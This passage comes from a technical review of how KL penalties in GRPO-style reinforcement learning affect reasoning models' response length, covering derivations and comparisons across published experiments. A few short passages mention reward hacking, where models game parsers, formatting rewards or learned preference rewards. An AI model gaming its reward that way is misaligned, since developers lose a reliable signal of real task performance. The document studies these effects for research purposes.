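If divergence is concentrated in this way, the penalty on a longer response need not be proportional to its length. For example, a model might add a 1,000-token check by raising the probability of "Wait" from 0.1 to 0.5 and then writing the check just as the reference model would. The word "Wait" adds 1.61 nats and the rest adds nothing. With KL in the reward at β = 0.001, the penalty for the whole check is 0.0016, compared with 0.05 if every token diverged by 0.05 nats. The penalty would be larger for a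 check in a style that is unlikely under the reference model. The policy can therefore write longer responses with little added penalty by making more frequent use of habits the reference model already has.

### The best policy under a right-or-wrong reward

A separate calculation gives the policy that would maximize reward minus penalty if training could reach any distribution over responses. That policy's average response length has a limit that holds for every β above zero.

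As the survey by Wang and colleagues showed, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response y by exp(R(y)/β), where R(y) is the reward, and rescales. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this by setting the derivative of the objective with respect to each π(y) to zero, with the probabilities constrained to total 1, which gives

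log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + R(y)/β + a constant

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what this means when the reward is 1 or 0. The multiplier then takes only two values, exp(1/β) for every correct response and 1 for every incorrect one. If the reference model answers the question correctly with probability A, the best policy does so with probability

μ = A · exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A · exp(1/β))

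At β = 0.001, exp(1/β) has more than 400 digits, so μ is indistinguishable from 1 for any question that the reference model solves at a measurable rate.

The same factor applies to a correct solution of 300 tokens and to one of 5,000, so their relative odds stay as they were. The best policy's average length is therefore

μ · L_correct + (1 − μ) · L_wrong

where L_correct and L_wrong are the average lengths of the reference model's own correct and incorrect responses to that question. A weighted average cannot exceed the larger of the two.

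Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and its correct responses average 900 tokens while its incorrect ones average 600. Its overall average is then 660 tokens, and the best policy at β = 0.001 averages 900. If the two lengths were swapped, the average would fall from 840 to 600. Length rises only if the reference model's correct responses were already longer than its incorrect ones.

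The possible increase depends on how hard the question is. Correct responses contribute A · L_correct to the reference model's overall average length, so L_correct can be at most 1/A times that average. For a question with a 20% success rate, the best policy at a small β can lengthen responses at most fivefold. At a 1% success rate the limit is a factor of 100, but reaching it would require the incorrect responses to have almost no length.

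Dymetman also gives the total divergence the best policy needs over a whole response, which approaches −log A as μ approaches 1 and never exceeds it. This limit is 1.61 nats for a success rate of 20% and 4.6 nats for 1%, regardless of response length. At 0.084 nats per token, the rate Huan and colleagues measured on mathematics, a policy would reach 1.61 nats in about 19 tokens. The policy in the example with 50 or 500 nats has changed far more than it needed to in order to be right.

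This calculation assumes a penalty on KL(policy ‖ reference) over whole responses, but responses with equal rewards also keep their reference proportions when the direction is reversed. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for this reversed penalty, called forward KL, on the choice among solution strategies. Each strategy's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a quantity that depends only on its reward, so strategies with equal rewards keep their proportions. The same reasoning applied to whole responses gives the same bound on length.

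GRPO's objective is further from this ideal. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that GRPO's stationary policies, the ones that training would leave unchanged, do not follow the exponential formula. This is partly because GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks as the policy settles on one output, so the penalty loses weight relative to the reward. For example, in a group of 16, the standard deviation is 0.5 with 8 correct responses and 0.24 with 15, so the same β has about half as much relative weight in the second case.

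### What reference resets change

Replacing the reference model during training does not raise the bound. If each stage of training reaches the best policy for its reference model, it multiplies the probabilities of all correct responses by one factor and those of all incorrect responses by another. After k stages, the combined multiplier for correct responses is exp(k/β), the same as after a single stage with a coefficient of β/k. Correct responses keep their original proportions to one another, and average length still lies between the original L_correct and L_wrong.

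In practice, resets matter because policies drift in ways that this ideal policy would not. With KL in the reward and the assumed 0.05 nats per token, a 10,000-token response incurs a penalty of 0.5 just before a reset and zero just after it. Any behavior the policy has learned since the last reset becomes part of the baseline. With KL in the loss, a reset also removes the pull on the stop token. If the stop probability after a first answer has fallen from 0.3 to 0.1, the old reference model pulls it back toward 0.3, while the new one holds it at 0.1.

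This fits DeepSeek's stated aim of giving the policy room to explore. Shah and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty.

### Why real runs exceed the bound

R1-Zero's average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Confirming that this exceeded the bound would require the base model's average lengths for correct and incorrect responses to each question. But for reweighting alone to produce a tenfold increase, the base model must have solved a typical training question at most 10% of the time and written far longer responses when it did. It is more likely that training changed the policy in ways the formula does not describe.

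One reason is that training stops well short of the optimum. Among policies that always answer correctly, the objective differs only by β times their divergence from the reference model. At β = 0.001, a policy that is 50 nats farther from the reference model than necessary loses 0.05, which is small compared with the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. When the KL term is in the loss, the policy doesn't receive even this weak signal in full. R1-Zero's run also went through its training questions only 1.6 times, with 16 responses per question each time, which is far too few for the policy to learn the right probabilities for the possible solutions to any one question.

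The other reason is that the same parameters produce the responses to every question. The bound applies to each question separately, and a policy could meet it on all of them only by adjusting its behavior on each one independently, but a neural network generalizes across questions. If rechecking helps on difficult problems, training makes "Wait" more likely in general, including on easy problems where the reference model's correct answers were short.

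Dymetman calls the first problem an optimization gap and the second misspecification, meaning that the model may be unable to represent the best policy. He illustrates misspecification with sequences of three symbols that count as correct when the first and last match. His policy chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it cannot directly copy the first symbol into the last place. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and the ideal policy would spread its probability over all nine. At β = 0.1, the trained policy instead put 97% on a single sequence.

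All of Dymetman's sequences have the same length, but the same kind of collapse in a reasoning model could raise average length well past L_correct. The bound limits the average, and the reference model gives a small probability to very long correct responses. If training samples one of these and rewards it, the policy becomes more likely to give similar responses to other questions, and only a pull proportional to β pushes it back toward the old proportions.

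## Why DAPO, Dr. GRPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero removed the penalty

Three recipes from early 2025 set β to 0, for different reasons. *DAPO* argues that there is no point in holding a model close to where it started, because learning long reasoning moves it far from there. Liu and colleagues, whose recipe Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") also removes two of GRPO's divisors, argue that a program checking answers stays accurate however far the policy moves, and that dropping the reference model saves memory and computation. The *Open-Reasoner-Zero* team found that the penalty slowed training and added settings to tune. Only this team compared response lengths from training with and without the penalty.

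### DAPO: reasoning takes the model far from its start

Yu and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is unnecessary for training long chains of reasoning. Preference training aims to adjust a model's behavior while keeping it close to the initial model, but a model learning long chains of reasoning can diverge a great deal from its initial distribution.

The conclusion also requires that the penalty would block useful movement, and whether it would depends on β. In the earlier stop-token example, with KL in the loss, continuing had to add about 4.4 percentage points of accuracy to overcome the penalty at β = 0.04, but only about 0.1 at β = 0.001. The argument is therefore good against a strong penalty with a fixed reference model, but weak against the penalty DeepSeek used. DeepSeek's run on Qwen2.5-32B kept that weak penalty, with resets of the reference model, and reached 47% on AIME 2024,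 close to DAPO's 50%.

The word "far" also needs some qualification because the Qwen Pilot Team found that a DAPO-trained model differed from its base model mainly at a small share of tokens.

DAPO's experiments don't supply the missing premise. Yu and colleagues began with ordinary GRPO and got only 30% on AIME 2024. They put the shortfall down to noisy rewards, unstable training and entropy collapse. (Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When it collapses, the responses to a question become nearly identical, and GRPO has little to compare.) They then added five techniques, one after another:

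| Step | What it changes | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | – | 30 |
| Overlong filtering | Leaves truncated responses out of the loss | 36 |
| Clip-Higher | Raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 | 38 |
| Soft overlong punishment | Lowers the reward as a response nears the output limit | 41 |
| Token-level loss | Averages over all tokens in a group | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | Skips questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

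No row in the table covers the KL term, and Yu and colleagues do not give the β of their starting run. If that run had a penalty, the effect of removing it is mixed into one of the other steps, and if it had none, β was 0 in every row. Either way, the 20-point rise is not evidence about the penalty. Even the gains for the techniques in the table depend on the order in which they were added, since each was tested only on top of the earlier ones.

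### Dr. GRPO: a checker that stays accurate

Liu and colleagues reason that the KL penalty was originally meant to keep the policy within the range where a learned reward model is accurate. A rule that compares a final answer with a stored one isn't limited to such a range, so there is no longer a reason to keep the policy close to the reference model, and they can remove the KL penalty.

This argument is sound for problems with whole-number answers, because comparing the model's final number with the correct answer is as reliable at training step 10,000 as at step 1, whatever reasoning comes before it.

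Other checkers have weak spots that a drifting policy could exploit. A program has to parse an answer such as 11 − 2√6 before comparing it with the correct one, and parsers make mistakes. Yu and colleagues rewrote their training problems for this reason, and the revised version of that one asks for the sum of the three integers in the expression, 19. A policy that drifted into unusual notation might cause more parsing errors than the base model did. With code, a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* describes logic puzzle projects whose developers had to design the formatting rewards carefully to prevent models from gaming them. These problems are probably smaller than those of a learned reward model, and developers can fix many of them by improving the checker.

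An accurate checker doesn't prevent overfitting either. Yu and colleagues report that the final reward on training problems often had little correlation with accuracy on held-out ones.

The argument also applies only when every reward comes from a rule. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a second stage of reinforcement learning that mixed rule-based rewards with rewards from learned models of helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The original case for the penalty still holds in such a stage.

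Liu and colleagues add that removing the penalty may improve performance, but they cite *Open-Reasoner-Zero* for this. They set β to 0 throughout their paper, including in the ordinary GRPO runs they compare with Dr. GRPO. Their experiments therefore test the effect of the divisors, which influence length separately, but not the effect of the penalty.

### Other things the penalty might protect

When a rule scores only the final answer, a penalty for moving away from the reference model could in principle preserve some of the qualities the rule doesn't score, including general knowledge, readable text and the tendency to end a response. It could also keep training stable.

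*Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) calls the KL penalty critical to preserving the base model's capabilities, but removing it from a GRPO run in that paper only changed average accuracy from 53.4% to 54.0%. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* suggests that a model can keep its general knowledge without the penalty. After training at β = 0, its 32-billion-parameter model scored 84.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 74.4% on the harder MMLU-Pro. The base model scored 83.3% and 55.1%. Neither exam would reveal a decline in other abilities, such as essay writing.

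DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with the KL penalty, but its reasoning was still hard to follow and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's training on several languages. If so, the penalty was poorly suited to preventing it, since a KL term does little against behavior the reference model already has. Resetting the reference model would also have made any new behavior part of the baseline within 400 steps. For DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, which made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance.

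Stopping behavior broke down in another run with a KL penalty. In *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a team at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight consecutive runs with β = 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's value. Response length suddenly increased during the third run, after the team had added instruction-following tasks, mainly because the model repeated its answer and failed to emit the end-of-sequence token. As with language mixing, the developers targeted the problem directly, in this case by penalizing responses that did not end properly, which modestly shortened responses. A larger β might have prevented the breakdown, but it would also have restrained useful changes.

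The evidence on stability is more favorable to some kind of KL term. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without one collapsed when the only reward came at the end of a sequence, and its error rose during training. Adding a KL term with β = 0.04 stabilized it. However, the models were trained from scratch and had no reference model, so the KL term penalized distance from the policy that had generated the current batch, which PPO's clipping also limits. The result supports limiting how far a policy moves while it reuses old responses, which is different from keeping it near its starting point.

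A penalty toward a frozen reference model can also slow entropy collapse. In NVIDIA's comparison, entropy fell sharply under plain GRPO at β = 0. A penalty of 0.0001 reduced the problem, as did Clip-Higher without a penalty, and NVIDIA kept both. Clip-Higher raises the upper clipping limit so that rare tokens can gain more probability. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token at 0.9 can rise almost to 1. *DAPO* removed the penalty but added Clip-Higher, so its success at β = 0 does not show that plain GRPO would do equally well without the penalty.

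### Memory and computation

The saving that Liu and colleagues mention is real regardless of how the penalty affects training. To compute the KL term, the training software has to keep a second copy of the model and run it over every response. The copy of a 7-billion-parameter model occupies 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. It takes much less memory than the policy in training because it needs no gradients or optimizer state, but it can still determine whether a run fits on the available hardware.

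In *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a project on science and mathematics reasoning, the policy and reference model together exceeded the memory of the team's two H100 GPUs, so the team removed the KL term. For such a team, the penalty would have to bring a substantial benefit to justify more hardware. DeepSeek, by contrast, kept a reference model for a policy with 671 billion parameters.

Setting β to 0 saves nothing by itself. The training code must also stop loading the reference model and computing its probabilities.

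### Open-Reasoner-Zero: slower training and more settings

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* compares training a 7-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty in the reward, with one in the loss, and with neither. Training without a penalty was the most stable and gave the best final performance, and response length grew more. The paper also reports that either penalty slowed training and used computation that could have gone toward improving the reward.

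A second set of experiments started from a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model and varied both the KL term in the loss and λ, the PPO setting for how advantages combine rewards with the value model's predictions. The best combination was λ = 1 with no KL term. In other early experiments, a KL term in the reward noticeably affected the model's reasoning ability. Some of these additional tests used different basic training settings, so they are less directly comparable with the main runs.

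The complaint about tuning is credible. A team that keeps the penalty has to choose β and an estimator, and decide whether to put the term in the reward or the loss and whether and when to reset the reference model. These choices interact, since the effect of a given β on long responses depends on where the term goes. Testing even a few combinations multiplies the cost of an already expensive run, and removing the penalty avoids this tuning.

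For stability, Open-Reasoner-Zero updated the policy only once on each batch of responses, so the policy was never trained on responses generated by an older version of itself. Instability from such stale responses, the problem in *Target Policy Optimization*, could hardly arise. DAPO, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, made 16 updates for each round of generation. Open-Reasoner-Zero's finding that training was stable without a KL term is therefore strongest for setups that also update once per batch.

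Still, this comparison is the only direct evidence behind the three decisions. DAPO offers no comparison of its own, and Liu and colleagues rely on this one when they suggest that removing the penalty improves performance. The agreement among the three recipes therefore does not come from three independent tests.

### Recipes that kept a penalty

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the first reinforcement-learning stage of the DeepSeek-R1 model kept R1-Zero's β and reference resets and set the clipping fraction ε to 10, compared with 0.2 in most recipes. At that value, clipping takes effect only after a token's probability has risen elevenfold, and it never limits a decrease. The paper warns that a lower value can remove the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one may cause instability. With clipping this loose, the small KL term was one of the few remaining restraints on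 the policy, so DeepSeek had more reason to keep it than a team using tight clipping.

According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model from early 2025, was trained with a penalty on the squared log-ratio between the current policy and the recent version that generated the responses. Because this reference point moves during training, the penalty restrains each round but, like clipping, does not limit the total distance from the starting model.

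The survey also lists Light-R1 and Logic-RL among the projects that kept a KL term and improved substantially. Light-R1 trained a 14-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and then fine-tuned further, to 74.0% on AIME 2024. The distilled model scored 69.7% before the extra fine-tuning, so the gain includes the effect of that step. Logic-RL started from a 7-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions and trained it on about 5,000 logic puzzles. The survey describes no matching run without the penalty for either project. Together with projects it lists as having dropped the penalty, such as SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo, they show that models can improve with or without it.

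NVIDIA's team gives the most explicit defense of the penalty in *Scaling Up RL*. They say the case for removing it often applies to base models, which have had no fine-tuning. They started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that already wrote coherent reasoning, and they wanted to keep that ability during long training. Over about 16,000 GPU-hours, average scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

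In that project, the team found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss, which made the policy's updates smaller. They therefore reset the reference model to a recent copy of the policy when progress stalled or validation scores fell. When they extended the first run without a reset, scores on a programming benchmark dropped sharply even though the penalty was on. The resets restored progress, but they also cleared the optimizer's internal state, so the new reference model may not fully explain the recovery.

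The difference between base and fine-tuned models explains some of the disagreement. Light-R1 and Logic-RL fit this explanation, since both started from fine-tuned models and kept the penalty. Skywork-OR1 doesn't fit, because it also started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this one with 7 billion parameters, but dropped the penalty. According to the survey, the KL term had held the policy so close to the reference model that accuracy on AIME 2024 leveled off. Du and colleagues also used no penalty when they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was already a reasoning model. NVIDIA's smaller β and its resets may explain why the penalty did not have the same effect in its training, but no experiment has compared the two setups directly.

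### Practice since late 2025

By late 2025, some researchers were setting β to 0 largely by convention. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) does so "for simplicity in optimization" and cites DAPO and two other recent papers as precedents. DAPO has also become a standard baseline. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, trained Qwen3 models with the DAPO objective and compared their own method with it. Studies that use DAPO's published objective adopt β = 0 along with its clipping and loss averaging, even when the penalty is irrelevant to their question.

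Some research code still includes the KL penalty. *Target Policy Optimization* used a KL coefficient of 0.001 for both its new method and the GRPO baseline in its language-model experiments on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

DeepSeek has moved toward varying the strength of the penalty by subject. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the KL term in its version of GRPO and adds the importance-sampling weight that the original formula left out of the k3 estimator. DeepSeek reports that this correction removes systematic errors from the gradient and helps training converge steadily.

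The company also found that the best penalty strength varies by domain. For mathematics, a weak penalty or none can give better results. This is consistent with all three early recipes, which removed the penalty and trained mostly or entirely on mathematics, but it does not support removing the penalty for every other kind of task.

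## Experiments that switched the KL penalty on and off

Several teams have trained the same model with and without a KL penalty, or with different values of β. In the mathematics and translation runs that tracked length, responses grew more when the penalty was weaker or absent. On a number puzzle and in code training with an unusual reward, the penalty seems to have kept responses from shrinking. The penalty therefore appears to slow changes in length in either direction. No comparison reliably shows how much growth it prevents.

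### Open-Reasoner-Zero: both placements against no penalty

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* seems to be the only work that has tested both placements of the penalty while tracking length. In the 7-billion-parameter comparison described earlier, it measured length on the training questions and accuracy on MATH500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. Benchmark accuracy is a better measure here than training reward, because including the KL penalty in the reward can lower the reward even if the model gives no more wrong answers.

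Response length and average benchmark accuracy both rose most without a KL penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* cites this result as evidence that the penalty can "significantly restrict" length growth. The result supports that in direction, but the size of the effect is unclear because the developers present the comparison as curves and their text gives no β, step count or final length.

The result for KL in the reward matches the mechanism's prediction. KL in the loss does not penalize a token for the KL of later tokens, but it also held length back. β may have been large enough for the pull on the stop token to matter, as it was at 0.04 in the earlier example. The penalty may also have slowed learning as a whole, including length growth. Both penalties slowed training, so slower learning probably explains at least part of the difference.

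Their Llama-based comparison provides less evidence about length growth. The best combination, λ = 1 with no KL term, also gave the most stable response length, but that does not mean responses got longer. The fine-tuned starting model had already learned long reasoning from examples, so its responses had less room to grow.

### Machine translation: length and quality come apart

In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied R1-Zero-style training to translation between English and Chinese. They trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO, with the coefficient β of the KL term in the loss set to either 0.01 or 0 (no penalty), and ran the experiment three times. The model had to put its reasoning and its translation inside separate tags. Responses in this format received 1 plus a quality score from COMETKiwi, a model trained on human judgments of translations, and all others received −3. Only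 the format part of this reward is strictly verifiable.

Without the penalty, average response length fell at first, then fluctuated and trended upward. Feng and colleagues link the early fall to the model learning the format and translating more directly instead of breaking sentences into pieces. They link the later rise to more discussion of meaning.

The penalty restrained length but not the gains in translation quality. Even without it, significant gains came before step 400, and the substantial increase in length came later. (One pass through the 13,130 training examples, at eight per step, takes about 1,640 steps.)

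A separate test also suggests that reasoning mattered little for translation quality. Feng and colleagues trained a version that produced only the translation, and it scored 69.6 on COMETKiwi for English to Chinese, compared with 69.4 for a version that reasoned first.

This may explain how a fairly small β could restrain length even with KL in the loss. In the stop-token example, β = 0.01 offsets a gain from continuing of about 0.02 standard deviations of the group's rewards. If the quality scores in a group have a standard deviation of 5 points out of 100, continuing has to add only about 0.1 points to overcome the penalty, but more reasoning about a single sentence may not add even that. Rechecking a competition problem can turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the gain can be many times larger, and the same β would then restrain length much less.

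It is less clear why responses grew at β = 0 if the extra reasoning barely improved the translations. The reward did not discourage extra text within the 1,024-token output limit, so length could have drifted. The way the training code averaged the loss could also have contributed, although the formula in the paper does not divide by response length.

### A tenfold change in β

Zhang and colleagues compared two nonzero values of β on mathematics problems, using one of their own policy-gradient methods. After 400 steps, the run with β = 0.0001 had longer responses and better scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 than the run with β = 0.001. The model was probably Qwen3-4B, which they used for most of their experiments. They suggest that longer responses may have helped performance, but the weaker penalty could equally well have increased length and scores separately.

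Unlike the usual penalty, this one measures distance from a recent copy of the policy, which the training code updates periodically, and it uses the forward KL divergence. The KL term is also part of the weight that multiplies the response's log-probability, which is neither of the two standard placements. The earlier estimates of how much β = 0.001 penalizes a long response therefore do not apply here.

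Zhang and colleagues also trained a version without the reference updates. Its scores recovered, its responses were longer, and its entropy was much lower. This is unexpected if reference updates loosen the penalty, because a fixed reference should then restrain the policy more. They do not state β for this run, so it may differ from the others in more than the updates.

Neither main run removed the KL penalty entirely (β = 0). The comparison shows that weakening an already small penalty can coincide with longer responses, but it doesn't show how much further they would have grown without any penalty.

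### When the reference model already writes at length

In R1-Zero-style training, the reference is a base model that usually writes short solutions, so the KL penalty tends to limit growth in response length. When the reference is a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which already writes thousands of tokens per question, the penalty can instead hinder shortening.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of the KL penalty on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The Skywork team first trained the model with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.001. From that checkpoint, they began a second stage with an output limit of 16,000 tokens and compared β = 0.001 with β = 0, keeping the original distilled model as the reference. With the penalty on, the policy's divergence from the reference fell rapidly toward zero, which means training was undoing the changes from the first stage. Accuracy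 on AIME 2024 then leveled off, so the team dropped the penalty.

The team reports divergence and accuracy for this test, but not response length. Results from its released mathematics model suggest that the penalty may have lengthened responses. The original distilled model averaged about 12,500 tokens on AIME 2024, and a first training stage with an 8,000-token limit reduced this to about 5,400. If the test's first stage shortened responses similarly, they would have lengthened again as the policy returned to the reference model. Accuracy could then have stalled even though responses were not too short.

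The KL term's pull is surprisingly strong, given how little β = 0.001 seemed to add to the loss in the earlier calculations. This is probably because the reward's push on a given token varies from batch to batch, while the KL term always pulls toward the same reference. Over many steps, a small but steady pull can outweigh a larger push that partly cancels itself out. NVIDIA's team likewise found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss, at a β ten times smaller.

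In other experiments, responses were shorter with a weaker KL penalty. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, responses became shorter as the KL coefficient β decreased, and some reached the answer without any reasoning. Accuracy was highest at β = 0.0075 and 0.01. Lowering β further did not improve accuracy, and raising it to 0.04 made accuracy significantly worse.

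Lian attributes the short responses to GRPO's division of each response's loss by its length, which gives each token in a short correct answer more weight. That cannot be the whole explanation, because DAPO averages the loss over all tokens in a group and showed the same effect. With only two responses per question, DAPO without a KL penalty produced noticeably shorter responses than runs with one, and also performed poorly. A simpler explanation may be that Countdown does not reward written reasoning. The starting model had been trained to follow instructions and probably explained its steps by default. A weaker penalty would make it easier for training to remove explanations that did not improve the score.

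Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, found a much larger drop in response length. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on programming problems using intrinsic rewards, which measure the model's confidence in its own output. These rewards are not verifiable because no program checks whether the code works. All four rewards they tested average a measure of confidence over the response's tokens, and shorter responses scored higher.

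Without a KL penalty (β = 0), average response length fell from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, depending on the reward. A GRPO run that used test cases, also without a penalty, had responses of about 5,300 tokens at step 100. Responses did not grow with this verifiable reward either, although the model started close to its output limit of 8,192 tokens.

Jin and colleagues also trained with a KL penalty of β = 0.005 and report that it moderately reduced the collapse in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Shorter responses were a central part of the collapse, so the penalty presumably kept responses longer. This is weak evidence about training with verifiable rewards, which don't depend on the model's confidence. But it fits Lian's experiments, where the penalty preserved the starting model's longer responses.

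### Training that broke down without a penalty

Some training runs do worse without a KL penalty for reasons that may have little to do with length. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to teach Qwen2-VL models to answer questions about distances, sizes and directions in videos. At β = 0, the reward for following the required format collapsed during training. Adding the penalty to the loss with β = 0.0001 prevented this. Liao and colleagues suggest that the nature of the task may have caused the collapse.

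The way GRPO computes advantages may explain why such a small penalty was enough. If every response in a group breaks the format and receives the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so the reward gives no gradient toward the correct format. The KL term still pulls the policy toward a model that can follow the format, and even a weak pull can be enough when no reward gradient opposes it.

Longer responses also did not improve scores in this work. The 2-billion-parameter model averaged 35.4 on the test benchmark when its training prompt asked only for a short answer, while models trained to think or observe first scored 29.6 and 31.2, respectively. A penalty that restrained response length would have done little harm to scores on this task.

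*Where to Look* (2026) reports another task on which a weaker penalty did more damage. The model had to move through a scene until it reached a target viewpoint. After supervised fine-tuning, it succeeded 24.8% of the time. GRPO training then reduced its success rate to 15.0% at β = 0.05 and to 9.4% at β = 0.01. The model also became worse at judging when to stop. These results do not include response lengths, and both values of β are far above those in most reasoning runs.

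Whether to use a KL penalty may also depend on the stage of training. *KairosVL* (2026), a paper on a model for reasoning about time series, compared using a KL term in both training rounds, in neither, and in the first round only. Using it only in the first round gave the most consistent results. The paper attributes this to freer exploration in the second round, but doesn't report whether responses also became longer.

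The table sets out the comparisons. A dash marks a value that is missing or unclear.

| Comparison | Starting model and task | KL placement | β | Steps | Effect on length | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, main | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics and reasoning | Loss, reward or none | –, –, 0 | – | Grew most without KL | Best without KL |
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Llama | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1, reasoning | Loss or none | –, 0 | – | Most stable without KL at λ = 1 | Best without KL at λ = 1 |
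| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, translation | Loss | 0.01, 0 | About 1,640 | Restrained at 0.01; fell, then rose at 0 | Little effect on gains |
| Zhang and colleagues | Probably Qwen3-4B, mathematics | Part of the weight on log-probability | 0.001, 0.0001 | 400 | Longer at 0.0001 | Better at 0.0001 |
| Skywork | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, tested on mathematics | Loss | 0.001, 0 | – | – | Stalled at 0.001 |
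| Lian, GRPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Countdown | Loss | Several, up to 0.04 | – | Shorter at small β | Best at 0.0075 and 0.01 |
| Jin and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, code with intrinsic rewards | – | 0.005, 0 | – | Collapsed at 0, less severely at 0.005 | Early gains, then decline at 0 |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2-VL, visual-spatial questions | Loss | 0.0001, 0 | – | – | Format reward collapsed at 0 |
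| *Where to Look* | Fine-tuned model, reaching a viewpoint | – | 0.05, 0.01 | – | – | 15.0% at 0.05, 9.4% at 0.01 |
| *KairosVL* | Time-series reasoning | Loss | – | – | – | Best with KL in the first round only |

### Slower learning or a separate effect on length

A penalty that slows all learning will also slow length growth, even if it has no particular effect on length. Suppose a model trained without a penalty reaches 40% accuracy and 1,000 tokens per response at step 200, then 60% and 2,000 tokens at step 400. With a penalty, the same model needs twice as many steps to reach each point, so at step 400 its responses are half as long as those of the model without one. At 40% accuracy, however, both models write 1,000 tokens. Comparing them only at equal steps would make this general delay look like a specific effect on length.

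*Open-Reasoner-Zero* reports that updating the policy once per batch of responses, rather than several times, gave both higher training rewards and longer responses. A larger training set did the same. Neither change acts directly on length, but both helped the model learn. Removing the KL penalty may have lengthened responses in the same way.

Comparing runs at equal accuracy helps, but it can also hide a real effect. If longer reasoning improves accuracy, a penalty that shortens responses will also hold accuracy down. When the penalized model eventually reaches the same accuracy as the unpenalized one, its responses may be just as long. The comparison would then show no difference in length, even though the penalty had been limiting length throughout training.

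A run with no penalty and a lower learning rate could separate these possibilities, if the rate were chosen so that accuracy rose about as fast as it does with the penalty. If the penalized responses were still shorter, slower learning could not explain the difference. None of these papers describes such a run.

The translation experiment is the best evidence that the penalty can affect length separately from its effect on learning speed. Quality improved with or without the penalty, but length differed, so slower learning probably doesn't explain the difference in length. The result may not extend to mathematics, because longer reasoning did little to improve the translations and so earned little reward to offset the penalty.

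The values of β are also hard to compare. They range from 0.0001 to 0.05, a factor of 500, and the effect of a given value depends on where the KL penalty is placed. In the earlier example, the same β penalized a 10,000-token response 10,000 times as heavily with KL in the reward as with KL in the loss. A fair test of the two placements would use a separate β for each, chosen so that both policies end up about equally far from the reference model, and then compare response lengths. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* does not describe matching the policies this way, so we can't tell from its results which placement restrains length more.

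Chance differences between runs add uncertainty. Feng and colleagues repeated their experiment, but most of the other comparisons appear to rest on single runs. Length can jump suddenly, as it did around step 680 in Open-Reasoner-Zero's training. If one run happened to make a similar jump 100 steps later than the other, comparing their lengths between the two jumps would show a large difference that the penalty didn't cause.

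Comparisons across papers are weaker evidence still, because the training data can determine whether responses grow or shrink. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports training the same vision-language model with the same algorithm on two sets of data. Response length collapsed when the model trained only on ViRL39k, a set of visual reasoning problems, but grew when DAPO's mathematics problems were added. A difference between two papers' length curves could therefore come from their training problems, even if only one used a KL penalty.

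The training code can also bias response length. Many PPO and GRPO implementations divide each response's loss by its length, which discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Using the same code with and without the KL penalty does not remove this bias. If the bias causes some of the growth in length, the penalty may be limiting that growth, and it might have much less effect in code without the bias.

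## How averaging the loss lengthens wrong answers

The original GRPO formula divides each response's loss by its length. A long wrong answer therefore receives a weaker penalty per token than a short one, so training can make wrong answers longer without correcting them. Liu and colleagues derived this length bias and designed Dr. GRPO to remove it. In their experiments, responses still grew without the bias, but by less.

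### A weaker penalty on longer wrong answers

In GRPO, every token of a response has the same advantage A. Apart from clipping and a factor common to the whole group, the formula weights each token's log-probability by

A / |o|

where |o| is the response's length in tokens. (The KL term has the same divisor.)

Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Each token of the short answer gets a weight of −0.01, and each token of the long one gets −0.001. Both sets of weights add up to −1, so the two answers get the same total penalty.

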